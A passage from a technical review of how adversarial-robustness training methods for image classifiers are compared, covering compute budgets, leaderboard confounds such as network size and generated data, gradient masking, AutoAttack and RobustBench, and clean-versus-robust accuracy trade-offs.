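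The most detailed re-test in robust training concerns certified training, which trains networks so that a verifier can prove their robustness. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) argue in *CTBENCH* that undertuning was systematic in earlier papers. They retrained the main methods in one codebase with the same schedule, the same verifier and a systematic search for settings. The older baseline, IBP, computes the range of values that each layer can produce when the input changes within the allowed limit. A newer method, MTL-IBP, mixes the IBP loss with the loss under a PGD attack. The table compares the certified robustness of the two methods.

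| Images and limit | Published lead of MTL-IBP over IBP | Lead after the re-test |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.43 points | 0.11 points |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.52 points | 0.10 points |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10.39 points | 8.42 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.47 points | 0.13 points |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 8.22 points | 7.91 points |

The three leads of about half a point shrank to about a tenth of a point, or roughly ten images in 10,000. The two large leads mostly survived. Other rankings also changed. On TinyImageNet, the older method CROWN-IBP rose from 17.93% to 22.14% and overtook two newer methods that had been well ahead of it. Mao and colleagues also corrected errors in how earlier code handled batch normalization, so tuning may not explain all of these changes.

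A re-test can also add a baseline that earlier papers left out. Some methods aim at probabilistic robustness, the chance that a network still classifies correctly after a random change to its input rather than the worst one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness for Free?*, found that earlier papers had compared these methods with only a few kinds of adversarial training. In their benchmark of 222 networks, ordinary adversarial training usually did better on both random and worst-case changes, although the specialized methods had higher clean accuracy. They also trained a hybrid that generates its training images as TRADES does but uses the loss of PGD adversarial training. They did this to separate the effects of the attack and the loss, which a comparison of the two complete methods cannot do.

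Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed one-step methods can match or surpass PGD adversarial training when compute is limited. On CIFAR-10, these methods surpass PGD adversarial training only when it is run without weight averaging. On their reduced version of ImageNet, the best one-step method, LIET, has 19.88% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 19.77% for PGD adversarial training with averaging. That 0.11-point lead is about one standard error over three runs each, so the two methods are about equally robust. LIET took less than half as long to train.

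## Unequal epochs, compute, model size and data

A table of robust accuracies does not show the training budget, the total computation a training run uses. Two methods can have very different budgets even when they train for the same number of epochs. Networks on a leaderboard often also differ in size and training images.

### Counting the cost of training

A simple unit of cost is the pass, in which the program runs a picture forward through the network and then works backward to get a gradient. PGD adversarial training needs one pass for each attack step and one more to update the weights:

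$$\text{passes per example} = \text{epochs} \times (\text{attack steps} + 1)$$

The default recipe of Pang and colleagues runs for 110 epochs with ten attack steps, which takes 1,210 passes. They also trained the same network for 15 epochs with a fast method that uses a single attack step, which takes 30 passes. The long run used about 40 times as many passes and reached 52.19% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 44.06% for the short run.

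A gap of eight points is far too large to be seed noise, so the long procedure does give more robust networks than the short one. But the runs also differ in epochs and learning-rate schedule, so they cannot show that ten attack steps are better than one. Testing that would require at least two more runs, one with a single step for 110 epochs (220 passes) and one with ten steps for 15 epochs (165 passes). The original two runs also cannot show which method makes better use of a fixed compute budget. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, the one-step method LIET came within half a point of PGD adversarial training, so training with a single attack step does not necessarily lower robustness by eight points.

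Counting passes only approximates compute. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) measures compute in units of one forward pass. A backward pass takes about one unit if only the gradient for the image is needed, and about two if the gradient for the weights is needed. Including its forward pass, an attack step therefore takes two units and a weight update three. Ten-step PGD adversarial training then takes 23 units per image and the one-step method takes 5, which lowers the ratio between the two budgets from 40 to 34. Ten-step TRADES takes 27 units because it also processes the unmodified image, and ordinary training takes 3. At equal epochs, TRADES thus uses about 17% more compute than PGD adversarial training.

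Network size matters more. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, give 10.5 billion arithmetic operations for one forward run of WideResNet-28-10, a common network with 28 layers, and 77.6 billion for the larger WideResNet-70-16. An epoch with the larger network therefore takes about seven times as much compute. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, list only half as many operations for WideResNet-70-16, 38.81 billion, probably because they count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. Papers that report compute should therefore explain how operations were counted.

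Debenedetti and colleagues noted in 2023 that none of the popular robustness benchmarks accounted for training compute. Some newer ones do, including Pan and Yao's benchmark and the probabilistic-robustness benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, which reports training time.

### Three meanings of a fair budget

Researchers comparing two training methods can give both the same number of epochs, give both the same amount of compute, or train each for as long as suits it best, and this choice can change which method wins. Wu and colleagues trained two sizes of vision transformer, a type of network that divides a picture into patches and learns how they relate. ViT-B/2 has 85 million weights and ViT-L/2 has 302 million. These are architectures rather than training methods, but comparing them raises the same problem. The hours below are calculated from the training speeds that Wu and colleagues report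 for their hardware, with 50,000 images per epoch.

| Rule | ViT-B/2 | ViT-L/2 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal epochs | 71.31% (2,000 epochs, 2.6 hours) | 72.17% (2,000 epochs, 8.5 hours) | larger |
| Roughly equal compute | 72.52% (6,000 epochs, 7.9 hours) | 72.17% (2,000 epochs, 8.5 hours) | smaller |
| Best reported run of each | 72.52% (6,000 epochs, 7.9 hours) | 74.97% (10,000 epochs, 42.7 hours) | larger |

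These appear to be single runs, and the gap of 0.35 points at equal compute could easily be seed noise. The last row approximates the third rule because Wu and colleagues did not train the smaller network for longer than 6,000 epochs, so its best result may be higher.

How long to train each method depends on the claim the comparison is meant to support. Equal epochs makes sense when both methods use about the same compute per epoch, as PGD adversarial training and TRADES do. A reader with a fixed amount of hardware needs a comparison at equal compute. Training each method to its own optimum supports a claim about the highest robustness a method can reach, regardless of compute.

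Methods compared at equal compute should be allowed to use less than the full budget. The one-step method would need 605 epochs to use 1,210 passes, and robust overfitting or catastrophic overfitting could ruin the network long before then. Requiring the full budget could therefore penalize the one-step method for using less compute per epoch.

### Network size and extra images

RobustBench includes networks that share most of their listed properties, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how much each property affects robustness. The table below uses the RobustBench rankings for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, in copies from April 2026. All figures are accuracies under AutoAttack.

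| What changed | What stayed the same | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 to WideResNet-70-16 | paper, epochs, number of generated images | 63.44% to 66.11% | 32.06% to 34.64% |
| Extra training images added | paper, WideResNet-70-16 | 57.20% to 65.88% | 30.03% to 36.88% |
| Newer loss function | WideResNet-28-10, number of generated images | 67.31% to 67.73% | 38.83% to 39.18% |

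The larger network adds about 2.6 points, and the extra images add 7 to 9. The new loss function adds about 0.4, which is roughly one standard error for single runs with a standard deviation of 0.3. Readers could therefore easily credit a new loss function with a gain that came from a larger network or more images.

The effect of extra images also depends on the network. Wu and colleagues trained ViT-B/2 for 1,000 epochs with different mixtures of real and generated images. Its accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack was 56.85% with only the real CIFAR-10 images and 73.77% when 90% of the images were generated. This 17-point gain is about twice what WideResNet-70-16 gained from extra images on the leaderboard, although the attacks and recipes differ.

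The better architecture may thus depend on the data. Without extra images, WideResNet-70-16 reached 57.20% under AutoAttack, slightly above the transformer's 56.85% under PGD, a weaker attack. With 50 million generated images and 2,000 epochs each, ViT-B/2 led 71.31% to 70.69%. Some of the transformer's weakness on real images alone may be due to robust overfitting, because Wu and colleagues always kept the last checkpoint.

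Larger networks also tend to be more robust under other kinds of training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) fitted a line to the average success rate of several image changes, such as random perturbations and overlaid shapes, and found that it fell by about 13 points for each tenfold increase in the number of weights, largely regardless of the training method. This is a correlation among existing networks that differ in more than size, and random changes are a much weaker test than PGD.

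Mismatched architectures can also distort comparisons of clean accuracy. Bunzel found that robust CIFAR-10 networks had clean accuracy on average 12.0 points lower than the best ordinary network, but only 7.6 points lower than ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture.

### The top of the leaderboard

Four of the top ten CIFAR-10 entries modify or combine networks that others had trained. One of them, MeanSparse, has the highest accuracy under AutoAttack, at 75.28%, but ranks second because another attack lowers its accuracy to 73.10%. The table shows the six entries that came from new training runs, followed by the next entry on the leaderboard.

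| Network | Added images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Listed differences from the row below |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated | 73.71% | network |
| WideResNet-82-8 | 300 million generated | 71.59% | network and images |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 71.07% | network |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 70.69% | network and images |
| WideResNet-28-10, newer loss | 20 million generated | 67.73% | loss function |
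| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million generated | 67.31% | network and images |
| WideResNet-70-16 | real photographs | 66.58% | |

Of the six pairs of adjacent entries, three differ in both network and number of images, and two more differ only in network. The remaining pair has the same network and number of images, and its gap is the second smallest, after the gap between the two 70-layer networks. According to Wu and colleagues, the top entry also trained for longer, at 10,000 epochs, compared with 2,000 for the two 70-layer networks with 50 million generated images.

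Wu and colleagues' own result is missing from this copy of the leaderboard. They report that ViT-L/2 reaches 74.97%, 3.9 points above the best earlier network, RaWideResNet-70-16, at 71.07%. But the transformer trained for 10,000 epochs and the older network for 2,000. When both train for 2,000 epochs, the lead is 1.1 points, so 2.8 of the 3.9 points came from longer training.

The transformer leads Bartoldson and colleagues' top entry by 1.26 points. Both networks trained for 10,000 epochs, and the other network had better generated images. The smaller ViT-B/2 also supports the claim about architecture, since it leads WideResNet-70-16 by 0.6 points at equal epochs while using 44% fewer operations per forward pass.

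The transformers also used a different optimizer, Lion. Wu and colleagues checked whether this explained the lead by training WideResNet-28-10 with Lion, and got 67.42% instead of 67.31%. However, they chose the TRADES weight and label smoothing for the transformers after comparing results on the test set. A lead of about one point from the architecture is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that longer training helps.

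### Curves of robust accuracy against compute

Researchers can compare methods at several compute budgets instead of choosing one. They train each method at, say, a quarter, half and all of the available compute, tune it at each budget, and plot robust accuracy against compute. The two smaller runs together add only 75% to the compute used by the full run, not counting tuning and repeated seeds.

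The vertical distance between two curves shows how much accuracy a method gains at a fixed budget. The horizontal distance shows how much compute it saves at a fixed accuracy. If $a_A(C)$ and $a_B(C)$ are the accuracies of methods A and B with compute $C$, the saving is the factor $m$ for which

$$a_B(mC) = a_A(C)$$

If $m = 2$, method B needs twice as much compute to match A. If the curves cross, neither method is better in general, so a claim that one is better has to specify the compute budget.

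Even two measurements per curve can help show how much of a larger model's lead comes from compute. Tripling the training of ViT-B/2 raised its accuracy by 1.2 percentage points. If each further tripling did the same, ViT-B/2 would reach about 74.4% with the 42.7 hours that ViT-L/2 used for its best run. ViT-L/2 would then lead by about 0.6 points instead of 2.5. Extrapolating this far from two measurements is risky, but the result suggests that most of the lead comes from the larger training budget.

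Debenedetti and colleagues built a curve from 320 CIFAR-10 networks that differed in size, loss, attack steps, epochs and use of generated images. They divided the range of compute into 19 intervals, took the highest AutoAttack accuracy in each, and fitted

$$\text{accuracy} = K \times \text{compute}^{\alpha}$$

with $\alpha = 0.01$. With this exponent, ten times as much compute would raise a robust accuracy of 60% to only about 61.4%. Taking the maximum in each interval also favours intervals with more runs, and there are no repeated seeds. One of the larger runs took more than 16 days on four graphics processors, which makes repetition expensive.

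Results from different papers should not be plotted on one curve. Debenedetti and colleagues tried to reproduce a published network with the same listed settings, but got 59.92% instead of 63.58% and could not find the reason. By their fitted formula, closing that gap through compute alone would take several hundred times as much compute.

Bartoldson and colleagues used far more training images and found that robustness rose more steeply with compute. Their top network used at least five times as much compute as the earlier 70.69% network and was three percentage points more robust, although part of the gain came from better generated images. Debenedetti and colleagues used at most one million generated images, so their longer runs mostly repeated the same images. Extra compute seems to help much more when the network also trains on new images.

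To predict results at other budgets, Bartoldson and colleagues modelled the loss under attack as

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training images that the network sees. The other letters are fitted constants, some of which depend on the quality of the generated images, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are unrelated to the earlier uses of those letters. The first term falls as the network grows and the second as it sees more images, while $E$ remains however large the budget is. Training compute in their setting is about $7{,}822\,ND$ operations, so at a fixed budget a network twice as large can see only half as many images. Minimizing the loss under this constraint gives the best combination of size and images for each budget. With high-quality images, both should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the compute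 calls for roughly three times as many weights and three times as many images.

Their calculation indicated that the earlier 70.69% network was too large for its compute budget. They trained a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, using the same total compute and about 3.4 times as many images, and reached 71.59%. Both networks used TRADES, so the 0.9 points came from dividing the budget better between network size and data, and from slightly better generated images. A comparison at equal compute is therefore still unfair if one method uses a badly chosen network size. Each point on a curve should come from the best combination of size and data at that budget.

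A curve can also show how much compute is needed to reach a fixed target. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed public results on text classifiers built from Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes. The adversarial training compute needed to push the attack success rate below 10% grew with model size $N$ as $N^{0.60}$, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. Doubling the model size therefore required about 1.5 times as much compute. The training recipe also varied with model size, so size alone may not explain the trend. Running the same analysis for two training methods would show whether one needs less compute at every size or only for small models.

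## Weak attacks and standardized evaluation suites

Even when two methods have equal budgets and equally good settings, a paper can rank them wrongly because its test attack works better on one network than on the other. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and the gap between them depends on both the attack and the network.

### When the attack misses more on one side

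As with checkpoints, a measured score is $a + g$, the true robust accuracy plus the share of images on which the attack misses a harmful change. The measured lead of method A over method B is then

$$(a_A - a_B) + (g_A - g_B)$$

A weak attack does not distort a comparison between models A and B if it misses adversarial examples for the same number of images on each. If it misses more on A, it overstates A's robustness relative to B's, and the ranking reverses when the difference in misses exceeds B's true lead.

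Croce and Hein found such a reversal when they ran AutoAttack on published CIFAR-10 networks. One paper had reported 68.7% robust accuracy for its network and another had reported 62.5%. AutoAttack lowered these figures to 36.45% and 59.53%, so the first network went from six points ahead to 23 points behind. Running the same attack on both networks can still rank them wrongly. A version of PGD with automatic step sizes and the usual loss gave robust accuracies of 71.40% and 61.74%.

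Smaller errors are harder to notice. Pang and colleagues tested a weaker attack during training, which stops altering a picture soon after the network misclassifies it instead of always taking every step. These are the results for an 18-layer network.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full length | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| Stopped early | 86.56% | 53.22% | 46.04% |
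| Change | +4.04 points | −0.36 points | −2.47 points |

Testing only with PGD would suggest that the trick adds four points of clean accuracy with almost no loss of robust accuracy. Under AutoAttack, robust accuracy falls by 2.5 points. These results appear to come from single runs, but with a standard deviation of 0.3 points between seeds, the loss is almost six standard errors from zero. Two other versions of the trick also lost 1.91 and 2.55 points.

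Adding steps to PGD may not strengthen the attack, because its loss often levels off after a few steps. The choice of loss can matter more. Croce and Hein tested versions of ordinary PGD on 43 networks. The strongest left an average robust accuracy of 54.84% with the usual cross-entropy loss and 50.47% with a loss they designed. Setting step sizes automatically lowered the second figure to 48.53%.

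### Gradient masking

The largest errors come from gradient masking, which can arise by accident. A classifier gives each class a score and turns the scores into probabilities. With scores of 10, 6 and 2, the top class gets a probability of about 98%. Multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change the predicted class, but the computer rounds the other two probabilities to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss then also becomes zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. One network with this problem in Croce and Hein's tests had 81.30% clean accuracy and 79.67% accuracy under a PGD attack with cross-entropy loss, but only 40.22% under AutoAttack.

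*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three kinds of defence that mask gradients, and a way around each. Some defences include a step without a usable derivative, such as rounding the pixel values. The attacker can run that step unchanged but replace it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Other defences change the image or the network at random, and the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws. A third group passes the image through such a long chain of computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes, and the attacker can rewrite the problem in variables that avoid the chain.

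They also listed five warning signs.

| Observation | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack succeeds more often than a many-step attack | The many-step attack has probably got stuck |
| An attack without gradients beats one with full access to the network | Extra knowledge should never make an attacker weaker |
| Accuracy stays above 0% when the attacker may change the picture without limit | The attacker could replace the whole picture |
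| Random sampling finds harmful changes that a gradient attack misses | Gradients should guide the search better than chance |
| Raising the limit on the change does not raise the success rate | The larger limit still allows every smaller change |

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on networks that read voting ballots, found such a sign when one network kept 16% accuracy under an iterative attack that could change every pixel value by the full 255. The study attributed this to gradient masking and then refined its attack. The second sign appeared in the seed-dependent failures of TRADES, where Square Attack broke images that PGD could not.

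A network that shows none of these signs can still have masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case, but later papers on defences that add random noise began to treat it as a sufficient test. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that passing this test does not rule out masking. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) found strong masking even in fully differentiable networks.

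### Defences that failed under new attacks

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference, all presented as resistant to an attacker who knows the whole network. Seven relied on masked gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely, leaving at most 9% accuracy when the defence was used alone, and partly broke the seventh. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training. One of them, the network of Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy, which AutoAttack later lowered only slightly, to 44.04%.

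Researchers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that the share of defence papers with such tests rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then broke all thirteen defences they examined from leading conferences, although almost all had been tested with adaptive attacks. Many of those tests reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adjusting it to the new one. Their attacks used only known techniques and were simpler than those in the original papers.

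Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so their result of thirteen out of thirteen is not an estimate for the whole field. They reported every defence they chose, so they did not leave out any they failed to break. Several papers had combined a new defence with adversarial training and claimed that the combination was stronger than either part. Tramèr and colleagues found that many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training could not reliably find harmful changes against the new defence.

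Weak attacks still make some defences look more robust than they are. A more recent defence classifies a picture at several noisy resolutions and combines the results. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, reduced its robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. Re-evaluations need checking too. The first version of their report had a bug that made the changes to the picture ten times larger than the threat model allows. Such an attack can make a network look less robust than it is, so its result is no longer an upper bound on robust accuracy.

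### The four parts of AutoAttack

AutoAttack has fixed settings, so its results do not depend on the skill of the person running it. Each of its four attacks compensates for a weakness of the others.

The first part is PGD with automatic step sizes and cross-entropy loss. It starts with steps twice as large as the perturbation limit so that it can explore the whole allowed range. At set points, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss. Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, which someone has to tune for each network.

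The second part uses the same search with a loss that rescaling cannot affect. If $z_y$ is the score of the correct class and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores, the basic form is

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

For scores of 10, 6 and 2, with the first class correct, the loss is $-(10-6)/(10-2) = -0.5$. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves the loss at −0.5, so the gradient doesn't get rounded to zero. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets one wrong class at a time and tries nine wrong classes.

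The third part, FAB, minimizes the size of the change to the input instead of raising the loss. It uses gradients but can work on some networks that mask them. The fourth part, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so masking them does not affect it. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 queries.

The table shows the robust accuracy of four CIFAR-10 networks under each attack. Networks A and B are the pair whose ranking reversed. Network D is one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke. Its layers pass on only their largest outputs, which makes the gradients useless.

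| Network | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, rescaling-proof loss | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack | Original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% | 62.5% |
| B | 71.40% | 37.54% | 38.99% | 66.88% | 36.45% | 68.7% |
| C | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| D | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

Every attack except the second fails badly on at least one of these networks. Across all 49 networks without random elements, the second attack was never more than 12 points above the best single attack, while the first was up to 89 points above it, FAB up to 59 and Square Attack up to 70. On network D, the combined result is about two points lower than any single attack's, because different attacks broke different images.

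Averaging the results of the four attacks would be a serious mistake because it would give Network C a score of 31.3%, although the network has no robustness. Croce and colleagues list such averaging among the shortcomings of an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC.

### How RobustBench works

RobustBench fixes the threat model for each leaderboard, such as changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value on CIFAR-10 or 4/255 on ImageNet. In July 2026, Bunzel counted 186 networks on the four leaderboards for such attacks. Other leaderboards rank networks by accuracy on images with ordinary, non-adversarial damage.

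The maintainers accept a network only if its gradients are generally nonzero, it always gives the same output for the same input, and it doesn't run an optimization while classifying. Designs that break these rules often make standard attacks fail without making the network more robust. An entry also needs a public paper and the network's weights, so that the maintainers can run AutoAttack themselves. They may temporarily list a network based on its developers' own AutoAttack results, but they mark it as unverified.

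AutoAttack also prints a warning when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level reached by the three gradient-based attacks. This automates the check for the second warning sign. The maintainers added the warning because of network D, where the difference exceeded ten points. They also invite outsiders to submit results from stronger attacks, and a separate column lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

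The collection of downloadable networks makes such checks easier and gives developers of new attacks more networks to test on. Developers had often used only two well-known ones. On one of these, by Mądry and colleagues, the best and second-best attacks differed by just 0.03 points, too little to tell good attacks apart.

### Arguments over standard suites

Researchers who test their own defence choose the attack and its settings, and they have little reason to look for a stronger attack once the result looks good. Croce and Hein note that even papers that tried to follow *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a widely used checklist, sometimes overestimated robustness. A standard suite fixes the attacks and their settings in advance, which also makes results from different papers comparable.

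Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automatic test can be enough, since none of their attack strategies would have worked on all thirteen defences. Croce and colleagues largely agree, presenting AutoAttack as a baseline and using adaptive attacks where it seems unreliable. The remaining disagreement is about which defences a benchmark should admit. RobustBench excludes whole families of defences, including some that may work. Its maintainers accept that this may bias the leaderboard, but they consider reliable results more important than openness to every design. They promise to relax the rules once a reliable standard test exists for the excluded types. They also know of no defence based purely on zero gradients that achieves competitive robustness.

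Researchers may also fit their defences to a known attack. Someone who tries many variants and keeps the one with the best AutoAttack score may be selecting for networks on which AutoAttack misses more adversarial examples. The maintainers guard against this with the warning and the outside evaluations, but the warning detects only one kind of failure, and the evaluations depend on volunteers. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites a newer attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. This supports treating AutoAttack's figures as upper bounds, but a count of wins does not show whether the differences were large enough to change a ranking.

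AutoAttack is probably adequate for most comparisons between training losses. Methods that change the loss usually leave the network's architecture unchanged, and variants of adversarial training have held up well under later attacks. A method that adds randomness, a new network component, or a step that cleans the image before classification should also be tested with an adaptive attack.

A standard suite helps only if researchers run it unchanged. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB, cut the attack from 100 steps to 40 and tested on 2,500 images, a quarter of the full set, which gave results about 0.5 points above the leaderboard's. It argues that comparisons remain valid because every network faced the same test. This holds only if the shortened attack misses the same number of images on each network. With that many images, a robust accuracy of 70% also has a standard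 error of 0.9 points.

Even the full suite standardizes only the attack across the models being compared. As Pan and Yao argue, a model's leaderboard rank does not isolate the effect of its training method.

### Small changes as a stand-in for real threats

Other critics object to the threat model itself. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) found that simple detectors recognize almost all images that AutoAttack has altered by up to 8/255, and concluded that such attacks would rarely succeed in practice. It also found that AutoAttack becomes less effective as image resolution rises. But AutoAttack does not try to avoid detection. An attacker who knows about a detector can attack it together with the classifier, and Tramèr and colleagues broke several defences that relied on detection.

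A more serious objection is that real attackers don't have to stick to one kind of change. In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested 16 defended networks against nine kinds of attack, including shifts in colour and small distortions of shape, each at 20 strengths. To adjust for each attack's difficulty, they divided a network's accuracy by that of the best network they could train against that attack. Average robustness had improved over time, but in the worst case every network did worse than random guessing. The worst-case result depends on how strong the strongest attacks in the set are, so it is less informative than the comparison between networks.

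Talluri reports a similar gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness for leading CIFAR-10 networks under several kinds of limit. Talluri also sees a contradiction between the reliability of fixed suites and the finding that new attacks reorder the rankings, but both can be true, because a suite can accurately measure robustness to changes of 8/255 while providing little information about robustness to shifts in colour.

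RobustBench's maintainers concede that a good score does not make a network safe to deploy. They defend the small-change model on the grounds that networks with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also tend to be more accurate on damaged pictures and on pictures from other sources. They also list several kinds of attack for future leaderboards. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) defend the model differently in *Position*. They call robustness to small changes a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved after a decade, and value it because researchers can define success, measure it and compare methods. They see little hope for vaguer problems without progress on this narrow one. They also describe the opposing view that researchers were right to move on to unrestricted attackers because those are the real threat. A gain on RobustBench is good evidence of progress on the narrow problem but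 much weaker evidence of practical security.

### Testing the attacks

Newer projects evaluate attacks as well as defences. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks, allowing each a total of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. They scored each attack by how close it came to the smallest adversarial perturbation that any attack had found for each image. When the change to each pixel was limited, the two versions of PGD with automatic step sizes came first on CIFAR-10, at 97.6% and 97.5%. No attack reached 100%, which supports using several attacks together. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) applies the same idea to attacks that search for the smallest adversarial perturbation.

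The same attack could perform very differently in different software libraries. On ImageNet, with a limit on each pixel value, automatic-step PGD scored 97% in one library and 39.1% in the original code, which used a different default loss. In another test, the score fell from 90.9% to about 26% because one library started the search five times instead of once and used up the allowed passes. Part of that second gap comes from the benchmark's limit on passes, but both cases show that papers need to state the library, the loss and the number of restarts as well as the attack's name.

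Standard tests are also spreading to other kinds of input. *VCR-Bench* (2026) brings datasets, attacks and defences for video classifiers under one protocol, and warns that testing a defence with attacks not adapted to it can overestimate robustness for video too.

Adaptive attacks may eventually be automated, although Tramèr and colleagues think they cannot be. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language-model agents could break published defences on their own. One agent broke 75% of the defences written as exercises but only 13% of those in real research code. An agent with a stronger model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the defences in research code. These rates are probably much higher now, because agents have become far more capable since March 2025, when the results were published. If agents could do this reliably, a benchmark could run an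 adaptive attack on every entry, including the types of defence that RobustBench now excludes.

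## Comparing methods that trade clean accuracy against robustness

Ranking methods by robust accuracy alone can produce an order that few users would accept, even if the accuracy is measured perfectly. *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training* (Levi and Kontorovich, 2023) compared eight robust training methods on CIFAR-10, averaging results over five runs. TRADES had the highest accuracy under AutoAttack, at 53.08%. Generalist, which trains one network on clean images and another on attacked ones and merges their weights at intervals, had 52.91%. But Generalist classified 91.03% of the clean images correctly, and TRADES only 84.92%. Choosing TRADES over Generalist would therefore lower clean accuracy by about six points for a gain of 0.17 points under attack, which could easily be seed noise.

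### Dominance and trade-off curves

One network dominates another if it is at least as good on both clean and robust accuracy and better on at least one of them.

| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| DBAT | 95.01% | 40.08% |
| Generalist | 91.03% | 52.91% |
| LBGAT | 88.22% | 52.86% |
| PGD adversarial training | 85.10% | 51.52% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% |

Generalist dominates LBGAT, PGD adversarial training and the three methods left out of the table. It very nearly dominates TRADES but does not dominate DBAT, the method Levi and Kontorovich propose. DBAT adds an adversarial counterpart to each class, so a network for ten classes learns twenty, and a prediction of "attacked cat" counts as "cat". The order also depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-100, LBGAT was 5.4 points more robust than Generalist but 2.3 points less accurate on clean images.

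Most methods have a setting that trades clean accuracy against robust accuracy, so each of these methods has a curve of results. Zhang and colleagues traced the curve for TRADES by training an 18-layer network with ten values of the weight on the robustness term. The table shows results for seven of these values, with robust accuracy measured by 20-step PGD.

| TRADES weight | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust points gained per clean point lost |
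|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% | 6.4 |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 2.7 |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% | 0.6 |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 0.3 |

None of these networks beats another on both clean accuracy and robustness, but each additional point of robustness lowers clean accuracy by more than the one before. The last step raises robust accuracy by 0.39 points, about one standard deviation of such a difference, and lowers clean accuracy by 1.18 points.

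The size of the perturbations used in training has a similar effect. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) found that clean accuracy fell as models were trained against stronger attackers. Such trade-off curves also exist outside image classification. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) traced one by changing the share of adversarial examples in a text detector's training data. Language models trained to resist jailbreaks can also refuse more harmless requests, which is known as over-refusal.

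A better method should move the trade-off curve between clean accuracy and robustness outward, rather than just reach a different point on the same curve. Tuning can also move the curve, as higher weight decay did for TRADES, so each method's curve should come from well-tuned runs.

### What a coin flip can achieve

Dominance is a weak test, because a network can be mediocre on both measures without being dominated. A stricter test compares the network with a random mixture of two others. If a fair coin flip determines whether network A or network B classifies each input, the mixture's clean accuracy is the average of the two networks' clean accuracies.

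For robust accuracy, suppose that the attacker knows both networks but not how the coin will land. Let $A(x')$ be 1 if network A classifies the picture $x'$ correctly and 0 if it does not, and define $B(x')$ in the same way. The attacker chooses one change $\delta$ to make the expected accuracy as low as possible:

$$\min_{\delta}\left[\tfrac12 A(x+\delta) + \tfrac12 B(x+\delta)\right] \;\ge\; \tfrac12 \min_{\delta} A(x+\delta) + \tfrac12 \min_{\delta} B(x+\delta)$$

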